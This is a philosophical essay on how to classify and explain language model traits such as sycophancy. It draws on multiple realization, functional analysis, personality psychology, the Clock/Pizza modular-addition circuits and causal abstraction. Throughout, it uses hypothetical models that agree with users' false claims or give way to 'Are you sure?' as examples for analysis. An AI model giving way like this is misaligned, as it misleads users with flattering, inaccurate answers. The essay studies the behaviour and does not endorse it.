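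The argument rests on how scientists actually classify, and Khalidi allows that neuroscientists sometimes take environment and history into account. A critic could say that they need to do so more often. But the argument seems to apply to some of the categories that researchers use for language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic agreement only if it matches a *false* claim by the user. A model might name Smith as the current minister when asked neutrally, but change its answer when a user says that Smith has resigned. If Smith is still in office, the reply is sycophantic agreement. If Smith resigned after the model's training ended, the model has accepted a correct update, even though the computation inside it is the same in both cases.

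The model has the same disposition before and after Smith resigns, since it would switch to the user's answer either way. But researchers who looked only at its circuits could not work out how many of its replies were sycophantic, because they would also need to know which claims were true.

### One disposition in differently built models

Suppose that models A and B respond alike in every situation. They then meet all of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. They are the same kind of model when classified by behaviour but different kinds when classified by circuit. The biased retrieval in A and the suppression in B are what make each model give way, and the difference between these circuits doesn't correspond to any difference in how the models give way. If a bare expression of doubt swayed B but not A, this last condition might not be met, because the circuits might differ only as a longer lever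 differs from a shorter one. Two models that bias retrieval in the same way but use heads in different layers would probably not count as multiple realization, since the position of the heads is no more relevant than the metal a corkscrew is made of.

So A and B can share one disposition that has two realizers, and a mechanist can't infer that they have two traits merely from the difference between their circuits. But the arguments for autonomy don't automatically support the dispositional answer either. Putnam's functional states are more than patterns of behaviour, because a machine table includes the internal states a system passes through. B passes through a state in which it has retrieved the right answer, and A may not. If A doesn't, and the table is detailed enough to include that state, A and B have different functional organisations even if they run on identical chips. Fodor likewise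 saw no chance that psychologists could identify kinds of psychological event by their behavioural consequences alone. He thought the states of an abstract automaton were a more likely basis.

Khalidi's position better supports grouping A and B together. He places cognition roughly at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, rather than the steps it follows. If A and B turn the same prompts into the same answers for the same reasons, they may belong to one kind at that level even though they follow different steps.

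"Realizer" can therefore refer either to a physical material or to the computation it carries out. Putnam's octopus example shows that a mental state might not depend on a particular chemistry, and a model's traits might likewise not depend on a particular make of chip. It doesn't follow that traits are independent of the computation, which is what distinguishes A from B. To reach that conclusion, a defender of the dispositional answer needs a further argument that character traits, unlike some other psychological states, involve no particular steps of processing. Existing definitions of sycophantic agreement give this some support because they leave processing out, but researchers chose those definitions partly because replies are easier to measure.

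Researchers could make progress without settling the metaphysics by testing whether generalisations about sycophancy are projectible. They could establish some in models like A, for instance that users who sound more certain get more agreement, or that asking for a short answer makes the model give way more often, and then test them on models like B. If most of them held, that would be evidence for treating sycophancy as one kind, as Fodor would expect. If they repeatedly failed for models that suppress the right answer, Kim's comparison with jade would be apt, and researchers would have a reason besides the difference in circuits to split the trait.

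## Whether a psychological explanation needs a mechanism

Fodor and Kim disagreed about whether psychological *kinds* depend on their realizers. Whether psychological *explanations* depend on them is a separate question. For example, doctors classify measles by the virus that causes it, but epidemiologists can explain why an outbreak ended by citing vaccination rates, without describing what the virus does inside a cell. Conversely, people call things fragile whatever they are made of, but may have to cite molecular bonds to explain why one glass broke and another didn't. So someone who classifies models A and B by their circuits might still explain some of the models' behavior without mentioning circuits.

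### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

The philosopher Robert Cummins described a kind of explanation that need not mention parts. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he rejected the assumption that people ascribe a function to something in order to explain why it is there. On his view, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood helps explain how the body circulates blood, not why vertebrates have hearts. He applied the idea to psychology in a 1983 book. A functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities, organised so that exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one.

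One of his examples is the afterimage that people see on a wall after looking at a bright light. It seems to shrink as they walk towards the wall. His analysis explains this by three simpler capacities: registering the size of the image on the retina, judging the distance to the wall, and computing an apparent size from the two. The retinal image doesn't change, so halving the distance halves the apparent size. An afterimage five degrees wide looks about 35 centimetres wide on a wall four metres away, and about 17 centimetres wide at two metres. The analysis attributes all three capacities to the whole person and leaves open which parts of the brain are involved.

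Craver objected that without real components, such an analysis either redescribes the phenomenon or guesses at how it might come about. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replied that psychologists can test an analysis without locating any components. Suppose they explain a child's ability to divide by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract. They can test each ability separately, and check whether a child who thinks that seven eights are 54 makes the corresponding mistakes in division. A child who divides by repeated subtraction would make different mistakes, and would need twelve subtractions to divide 84 by 7. As such evidence accumulates, the analysis goes from a guess to a well-supported account of how the child divides.

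Functional analyses, like Putnam's machine tables, can still distinguish A from B, because only the analysis of B would include suppressing an answer the model has retrieved. They would leave out only finer differences, such as which layers the attention heads are in.

### Whether functional analyses are unfinished

Piccinini and Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, which become full mechanistic explanations once researchers fill in the missing structure. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis separates three claims in this view: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand. Someone could accept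 the first claim and still think a functional analysis is good enough for many purposes.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Objects and what they do depend on each other. There is no retrieving, for example, unless something retrieves.
2. An explanation that describes only what happens, and not the objects involved, therefore leaves out some of what the behaviour depends on.
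3. Adding the objects completes the explanation without turning it into another kind of explanation.
4. Functional analysis is therefore incomplete mechanistic explanation.

Critics such as Lawrence Shapiro accept step 1 but deny that step 2 follows. Shapiro's example is a 1969 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to respond whether or not it had. Sternberg concluded that they checked the test number against the whole list before responding. If they had stopped at a match, "yes" responses would have been faster, because a list of six numbers would have required 3.5 comparisons on average when the number was there and six when it wasn't. Checking the whole list explains why the two times were equal, and naming the neurons involved would add nothing to that explanation.

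Rumana accepts this for questions of the form "why this rather than that?" and for general explanations of a type of behaviour, but thinks the argument succeeds when someone wants to know everything that made a difference to a single event. That seems right. "Because it suppressed the answer it had retrieved" is a good answer to "Why did B answer hydrogen rather than helium?", but a full account of what happened when B answered would have to include the heads.

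Rumana also sees a deeper difference, which is that functional analyses refer to tasks. If the standard for performing a task correctly doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, more structural detail won't supply that standard. Sycophantic agreement may be an example, since it requires the user's claim to be false.

Another objection, made in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, is that Piccinini and Craver argue from what functional analyses ought to be to what they are. A functional analysis might be better with mechanistic details, but that doesn't make it an incomplete description of a mechanism, just as a street map that would be more useful with bus routes isn't an unfinished bus map.

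### Matching a model's variables to parts

A related requirement concerns the mathematical and computational models that scientists build of the brain and behaviour. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, held that such a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. (Causal abstraction, a formal relative of this idea, applies to neural networks.)

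One of the models they discuss, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, describes what happens when people wag both index fingers in opposite phase and gradually speed up. At a certain speed the fingers suddenly switch to moving in phase. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model's equation is:

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

Moving in opposite phase (φ = 180°) is stable only while *b*/*a* is greater than ¼. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the model predicts the switch. But *a* and *b* don't stand for any muscle, neuron or connection, so Kaplan and Craver concluded that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

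Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, notes that Kaplan and Craver also claimed that models explain better as they include more relevant detail. Craver and Kaplan later stressed that many details are irrelevant and make explanations worse. Kaplan also gave a milder version of the mapping requirement, on which a model explains *to the extent that* its variables map onto the mechanism. A model with a few elements that match nothing in the mechanism could then still explain a good deal.

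### Explaining with parts that don't exist

Weiskopf's strongest example against the stricter version is JIM, a model of how people recognise objects by sight, which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It represents objects as arrangements of simple solid shapes called geons, such as cylinders, blocks and cones. A mug is an upright cylinder with a curved handle beside it, and a bucket has similar geons but with the handle on top.

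JIM has seven layers. The first represents the edges in a line drawing, and the second finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. The third works out attributes of each geon, such as whether its axis is straight or curved. The fourth and fifth work out how the geons relate, for example whether one is above or beside another. The sixth combines each geon with its relations, and the seventh identifies the object.

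The network must also keep track of which attributes belong together. When it is shown a mug, units for "straight axis", "curved axis", "upright" and "beside" are all active, but their activity alone doesn't show whether the cylinder or the handle is curved. JIM solves this by making units that represent the same geon fire in synchrony. To synchronise them, Hummel and Biederman added connections called fast enabling links, which carry no ordinary activation and work at infinite speed. They acknowledged that infinite speed is "clearly incorrect". Even so, JIM's performance resembles people's. Both recognise objects almost as well when a picture is enlarged, moved or mirrored, but do worse when it is rotated in its own plane.

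Brains have no infinitely fast links, and Weiskopf is certain that they have no dedicated high-speed fibres for this job. He doesn't regard the links as placeholders for a part that neuroscientists have yet to find, and Hummel and Biederman expected to keep them in later versions. JIM's layers may not match distinct brain areas either, since one area can contribute to several layers and a layer's work can be spread over many areas. Weiskopf still counts JIM as explanatory because it represents a causal process and researchers can use it to work out how recognition would change under new conditions.

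A mechanist can reply that neurons do synchronise their firing, even over some distance, so the links stand for a real activity. Weiskopf accepts that *something* does what the links do, but objects that if a "part" can be any process or property spread across the brain, it is no longer clear what calling something a mechanism rules out. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but the example gives less independence from mechanisms than it first seems to. The model must still be right about what the brain does, even if it is wrong about which things do it. If neurons never synchronised, JIM would be a poor explanation of human vision however well it matched people's performance.

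### When lower-level detail stops mattering

Weiskopf shows that a good explanation can omit or misdescribe parts, but this doesn't tell researchers when it is safe to do so. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, proposes a condition that does. Let *E* be the effect to explain, *X* a higher-level variable and *Y* a lower-level one. *Y* is conditionally irrelevant to *E*, given *X*, when three things are true:

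- Some intervention that changes *X* changes *E*.
- Some intervention that changes *Y* changes *E*.
- Once an intervention has fixed *X* at a value, no further change to *Y* that is consistent with that value changes *E*.

Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at red targets. *X* is whether the target is red, *Y* is its exact shade, and *E* is whether the pigeon pecks. Changing the shade from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but only because the target is no longer red. Changing it from scarlet to crimson has no effect. An explanation that cites redness therefore omits nothing that makes a difference to the pecking.

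This condition is stronger than multiple realization because it requires that none of the lower-level variation consistent with the higher-level state makes a difference. Woodward accepts weaker versions, in which a few rare values of *Y* matter or the condition holds only within a certain range. The temperature of a gas meets a weaker version, because almost any arrangement of molecules consistent with the gas's temperature and other large-scale properties leads to the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than a lower-level one would be, which is useful when nobody can construct the lower-level one.

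For a trait, *X* could be how often a model gives way to users' stated opinions, and *Y* could be the circuit that produces this behavior. Suppose models A and B both give way 80% of the time. The figures below are invented.

| Effect to explain (*E*) | A | B | Does the circuit matter once *X* is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to opinions on a new set of questions | 80% | 80% | No |
| Giving way to "Are you sure?" | 5% | 60% | Yes |
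| Giving way to opinions after engineers weaken the early heads | 10% | 80% | Yes |

The condition is relative to an effect, so the same trait can support an autonomous explanation of one thing and not of another. When the condition fails, researchers could replace the single rate with two, one for opinions and one for doubt, instead of classifying by circuit. If the circuit then makes no further difference to how a model answers users, they have an autonomous explanation again, as well as a behavioural reason to split the trait. This would not work for the last row, because no description of how the models respond to users will predict what weakening the early heads does.

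Woodward doesn't expect psychology to be fully autonomous. He thinks facts about the brain probably matter to many psychological phenomena even after researchers have taken the psychological facts into account, and that explanations combining both will be better in those cases. *Autonomy generalised* extends his account and also allows partial autonomy, where only some lower-level details matter.

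### Whether extraversion causes sociable behaviour

Woodward also holds that one variable can cause another only if the two are distinct, which roughly means that every combination of their values is conceptually possible. This is a problem for explaining behaviour by traits. If sycophancy is defined as how often a model gives in to users, then a model that always gives in can't have low sycophancy. The two variables are therefore not distinct, and the model's sycophancy summarises its behaviour without causing it.

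Psychologists have long argued about the same difficulty in people. Extraversion is one of the "Big Five" dimensions of personality, which researchers identified largely through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved variables behind the correlations among many measurements. People who say they like parties also tend to say that they have many friends, and a factor called extraversion can account for the correlation. In the simplest version, each answer depends on the factor and on influences specific to that answer:

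*x*ᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a person's answer to item *i*, θ is their level of extraversion, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects extraversion, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. If all the scores are standardised, and λ is 0.7 for liking parties and 0.6 for having many friends, the two answers should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Among people with the same θ, the correlation should disappear.

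According to *State of the Art Personality Research* (2015), a causal reading of such factors seems widespread among personality researchers. On this reading, extraversion is a common cause of liking parties and having friends. But even a perfect fit between the equation and the data would not show this. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden pointed out in 2003 that a factor which accounts for differences *between* people need not correspond to any process *within* a person. Ann's higher θ might account for her liking parties more than Ben does, even if nothing in Ann's head corresponds to θ.

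A biological theory could fill this gap. Hans Eysenck proposed in 1967 that introverts' brains are more easily aroused than extraverts', so introverts avoid stimulation that extraverts seek. Others have linked extraversion to the brain's response to rewards. *Fundamental questions* (2012), a commentary by Wilt and colleagues, points to theories like these and argues that someone can believe traits have biological causes without treating a statistical factor as a thing. If one of these theories is right, extraversion is distinct from sociable behaviour and can cause it.

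The common-cause reading most naturally suggests one mechanism per trait, but it doesn't require one. Suppose θ is the sum of a person's sensitivity to reward and their ease with strangers, which have separate mechanisms. If every answer depends only on the sum, the equation will fit just as well as if there were one mechanism. Researchers couldn't tell from a factor analysis of those answers whether there was one mechanism or two.

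### Traits as networks

In 2012 Angélique Cramer, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed that there may be no common cause. In their network model, the components of a trait influence one another directly. For example, people who like company go to parties, where they make friends, who invite them to more parties. On this view, extraversion is the cluster of connected feelings, thoughts and behaviours. Cramer and her colleagues compared a trait to a flock, which emerges from the coordinated movements of its birds rather than causing them.

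The two accounts make different predictions about interventions. Suppose a friend takes Ben to parties until he comes to enjoy them. If extraversion is a common cause and Ben's level of it hasn't changed, he should be no more talkative or popular than before. If extraversion is a network, the change should spread, and he may become more talkative and popular too.

Part of Cramer and colleagues' evidence was that a simple factor model fitted personality data badly. *The misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019) objects that the failure of one measurement model is no reason to conclude that the Big Five don't exist, since a more complicated factor model might fit. The objection is sound, but a factor model that fits well doesn't rule out a network either, because a network in which all the components reinforce one another can produce much the same correlations as a common cause. Experiments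 like the one on Ben would be better evidence, but psychologists can rarely change one component of someone's personality and leave the rest alone.

Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, welcomed the network approach but thought it treated the components too much alike. They wanted to add needs and comparators, which would give the network some organisation. For example, a person might compare the company they have with the company they need, and go out when they have too little. This resembles a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, because it explains sociable behaviour by simpler capacities without locating them in the brain.

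If the network model is right, no single mechanism produces all the sociable behaviours. Each link could have its own mechanism, with one explaining how liking company leads people to go to parties and another how going to parties leads to friendships. A mechanist could instead call the whole network one mechanism, since it consists of interacting parts whose organisation matters. But some of its links would run through other people, so the mechanism for Ann's extraversion would be partly outside Ann.

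### If-then profiles

The psychologist Walter Mischel had raised a more basic doubt in 1968. He observed that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another, seldom above about 0.3. Many readers took this to suggest that broad traits explain very little. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that people are consistent in a different way, in that each person has a stable profile of the form "if in this situation, then this behaviour", which averaging across situations hides.

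Their best-known evidence comes from a summer camp, where they and Jack Wright recorded how aggressively children behaved in several kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall while one reacted mainly to teasing and the other mainly to warnings, and many of these patterns were fairly stable over the summer. Extraversion could work the same way. Ann may be lively with strangers and quiet at work, and Ben the reverse, even though they get the same score on a questionnaire.

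In 1995 Mischel and Shoda explained the profiles with a system of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. A situation activates some of these, which activate or inhibit others until the person acts. Two children might differ because one interprets teasing as an attack and the other as a joke. This is a causal explanation with organised components, but, like JIM, it doesn't assign the components to distinct parts of the brain.

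| | What extraversion is | Does it cause sociable behaviour? | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A variable that lies behind the behaviours | Yes | One, or several that combine |
| Network | A cluster of components that reinforce one another | Its components cause one another | None behind the whole cluster; one per link, or the network itself |
| If-then profiles | An average over a person's profile | No, it summarises it | None for the average; a personal system behind each profile |

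These accounts could each be right about different traits, or about different aspects of the same trait. Sensitivity to reward might lead someone to seek company in general, while their expectations determine whose company they seek. But Mischel and Shoda's account gives the clearest reason to distrust a single score. If A gives way only to opinions and B also gives way to doubt, they have different profiles. Any average that rates them as equally sycophantic depends on how many questions of each type the tester asked.

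Language models allow experiments that would be impractical with people, and even researchers who start from behaviour can run some of them. Suppose a model tends to praise its users and to agree with their mistakes. A researcher could prevent the praise and change nothing else. If a common cause produces both behaviours, the model should agree with mistakes as often as before. If the behaviours instead form a network, in which calling a user brilliant makes the model less likely to correct them a sentence later, it should agree with mistakes less often.

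## When two mechanisms count as the same

Anyone who classifies traits by mechanism has to know when two mechanisms are the same. That depends on grain, which is how much detail a description of a mechanism includes. If the description is loose enough, models A and B have the same mechanism, because both take in a user's opinion and give a wrong answer. If the description lists every weight, no two separately trained models have the same mechanism. So a mechanist has to say how detailed the descriptions should be before comparing mechanisms.

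### Quarter-neurons and atoms

Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have no principled way of choosing how to divide a mechanism into parts. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when neurotransmitters reach the other. In the textbook explanation, the arriving neurotransmitters open channels in the cell's membrane, sodium flows in, the change in voltage opens more channels further along, and finally calcium enters and the cell releases neurotransmitters. But someone could also divide the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, or describe it atom by atom. Both of these descriptions are true and show organised parts connecting the input to the output, but biologists would reject them as explanations.

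Craver has proposed that genuine components should be detectable with different instruments, open to manipulation by researchers, present under normal conditions, and stable in their properties. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron meets all four requirements. If mechanists asked for the *most* stable parts instead, they would end up with the particles of basic physics. Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude quarter-neurons either, since altering one can change whether the neuron releases anything, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes the state of each quarter.

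Many mechanists recommend describing a mechanism one level down, in terms of its immediate components. Franklin-Hall replies that this advice is empty until they can say what a component is. She also asks why they should stop after one level. If looking inside a neuron improves an explanation, looking inside its ion channels should improve it further.

Mechanists can reply that they don't need a single right description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a neural network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. They hold that the most useful level of description depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard gives a reason to prefer channels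 to quarter-neurons, because a dentist who wants to numb a patient's gum needs a drug that blocks sodium channels, and studying quarters of a neuron wouldn't lead anyone to such a drug.

Williams and colleagues apply the point to sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's activations into simpler features. What looks like one feature under some settings can become several under others. This may only mean that the network has more than one useful description, though researchers often treat it as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features.

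This is a good reply about explanation, but it creates a problem for anyone who classifies traits by mechanism. If the right level of detail depends on someone's purpose, so does the number of traits. Craver accepts something like this when he says that human conventions help determine which mechanisms are of one type. Leaving out every detail that makes no difference to the phenomenon wouldn't solve the problem. As Bechtel and Mundale pointed out, people can describe the phenomenon itself coarsely or finely.

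### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks that do arithmetic are a good test because researchers can describe their inner workings with formulas. One example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some networks seemed to use a procedure that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, which Zhong and colleagues called Clock. Others seemed to use a new procedure, which Zhong and colleagues called Pizza. Both groups of networks reached perfect accuracy.

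Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock with *p* numbers, the number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 360° × *k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so *w* is 30°. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*).

Clock adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates, so it has to multiply them together:

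- cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*
- sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

Pizza instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The area around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

In both procedures, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score *Q* and chooses the highest:

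- Clock: *Q* = cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)
- Pizza: *Q* = |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)

To add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, both procedures start with 10 at 300°, which has coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 at 90°, which has (0, 1).

Clock's first coordinate is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866 × 1) = 0.866, and its second is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

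Pizza averages the coordinates and gets (0.25, 0.067), a point at 15°. It then has to double this angle. Zhong and colleagues give a simple way to do so, although their trained networks used a more complicated one. The simple method uses the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. Subtracting the midpoint's second coordinate from its first gives 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183. Repeating the step with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27°, and the nearest number is again 1.

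Clock requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention heads can perform, while Pizza requires only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute. This may explain why networks with ordinary attention tended towards Clock, and why networks tended towards Pizza when Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant.

### What tells Clock from Pizza

The two score formulas differ only in the factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock, the right answer gets these scores:

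| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on the last sum because 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of *k*, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

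"The Clock and the Pizza" turns the contrast between the two formulas into a measurement called distance irrelevance. The researchers group all the pairs of numbers by the difference between them, measure how much the right answer's score varies within each group, and average the results. They then divide this average by the variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on the difference between the numbers, as in Pizza, while a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters, as in Clock. Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85.

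Another measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were almost identical in the Pizza network (99%) but not in the Clock network (33%). Zhong and colleagues use this measurement mainly to rule out Clock and treat distance irrelevance as the better sign of Pizza.

Checking how well a formula fits is less reliable. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which still uses distance irrelevance to classify networks, reports that Clock's formula accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated from Pizza's formula. A researcher who tried only Clock's formula could easily conclude that it was correct.

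Distance irrelevance can be measured without looking inside the network, because it is calculated from the scores the network outputs. Clock and Pizza give the same answers but differ in these scores, so someone who counts the scores as behaviour could distinguish them on the dispositional answer. In a language model, such scores set the probability of each possible next word, so a difference in scores can change how often the model makes mistakes.

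Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks are hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. A splitter would then have to decide whether a hybrid has one mechanism or two.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because it is the only one on both lists.

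In the networks McCracken and colleagues studied, neurons do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles. It takes several circles to identify the answer, because one circle only narrows it down. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. The researchers found this pattern in both types of network and in simpler networks without attention.

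They compare the result to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points. Two programs can carry out the same search but store the unvisited points differently. Lumping Clock and Pizza together this way is compatible with splitting them, because the paper allows that very different circuits can carry out the abstract algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later challenged the claim that the circuits are different. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the first layer after the attention heads, where the two procedures should begin to differ. Clock should produce a ring of points there, whereas Pizza's midpoints should form a disc. For each circle they analysed, two dimensions accounted for more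 than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc in both networks. The team found the same similarity across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves, and concluded that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

They did find another shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of combined. The first layer of these networks forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Its neurons respond about equally strongly to every pair, while those in the disc networks respond most strongly when the two numbers are close. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still put both shapes in one family, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. A splitter could answer that the mechanisms really do differ, because flattening discards information.

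So the networks that Zhong and colleagues labelled Clock and Pizza are alike in some comparisons and not in others:

| What researchers compare | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Same |
| How far the score depends on the difference between the numbers | Different |
| Shape that the first layer forms | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same |

Someone who counts the mechanisms as different can cite the scores, while someone who counts them as the same can cite the other three rows. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of how a transformer learns modular multiplication, credits the 2023 work, as background, with showing that several algorithms can solve the task and the 2025 work with unifying them.

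Part of the disagreement is factual. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a splitter can no longer say that these networks differ because one adds angles and the other finds midpoints. The rest depends on what one chooses to compare. The networks look more alike in their first layer than in their final scores, so a finer description doesn't always reveal more differences.

### Causal abstraction

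Lumpers need to limit how abstract an algorithm can be. Otherwise they could say that every network that adds correctly uses the algorithm "add the numbers", and two networks would share a mechanism whenever they behaved the same way. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that makes "same algorithm" more precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm.

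Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched. Two matching pairs get a "yes", as do two mismatched pairs, while one of each gets a "no". A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. To find out whether a network uses it, a researcher would take these steps:

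1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. Here *B*₁ is whether the first pair match, *B*₂ is whether the second pair match, and the output *C* is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.
2. Write the network as a causal model too, with its activations as the variables.
3. Propose a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's. In a simple network, two units might compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are numbers that stand for the first two objects. The units have equal values only when the objects match, so together they can stand for *B*₁.
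4. Pair each intervention *i* on the network with an intervention ω(*i*) on the algorithm. Changing those two units, for example, might correspond to switching *B*₁ from "match" to "mismatch".
5. Check that the two models agree after every such intervention.

The final condition is:

τ(result of running the network after *i*) = result of running the algorithm after ω(*i*)

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network outputs "no". The researcher copies in the values the two units take when the first pair *doesn't* match. According to the algorithm, both pairs now count as mismatched, so the answer should become "yes". If the network's answer doesn't change, the mapping is wrong, even if the network gets every ordinary question right.

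Trained networks rarely encode a variable like *B*₁ in a few particular neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to redescribe the activations before applying the test. They say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test after an allowed type of redescription. In a network trained on this task, rotating the space of activations in one layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

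Two networks then use the same algorithm if one causal model passes the test for both of them. Sameness is therefore relative to a causal model, which seems right. A and B both fit a model in which a question and an opinion lead to an answer, but a model that adds a variable for the answer retrieved along the way can't fit both. Suppose a researcher copies that variable's value from a run with no opinion into a run in which the user has suggested hydrogen. A should answer helium, because the opinion no longer affects retrieval and nothing suppresses the result. B should still answer hydrogen, because it had retrieved helium anyway and suppresses it afterwards. Causal abstraction doesn't settle whether the extra variable ought to count when someone classifies traits, but it gives a definite answer once they have decided.

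### When any mapping is allowed

Whether two mechanisms are the same has a definite answer only if the theory limits which redescriptions count. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, provided the network is large enough and its layers preserve most of the information they receive. If A and B behaved exactly alike and met these conditions, each would implement the other's algorithm as well as its own.

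Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that checks whether the first pair of objects match, then works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately. But the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine whether the second pair match. A mapping can therefore locate *B*₂ in the circuit, provided that some interventions rewire the circuit as well as setting values. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

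Sutter and colleagues found that the required mappings could be hard to learn in practice. In one experiment, though, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random, untrained weights, which couldn't do the task. With such a flexible mapping, most of the computation may happen in the mapping itself.

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations and other linear ones. This is partly justified because later layers can easily use information that earlier ones store in a linear form. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear mapping captures, although Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model.

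They prefer to keep the permissive definition and deny that every implemented algorithm explains what a network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child really compares the pairs, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces she practised on. A model that can tell whether a price in dollars falls within a range should also be able to do this for prices in lira, if it treats both as the same problem. An artificial mapping tailored to one set of inputs is unlikely to support such predictions.

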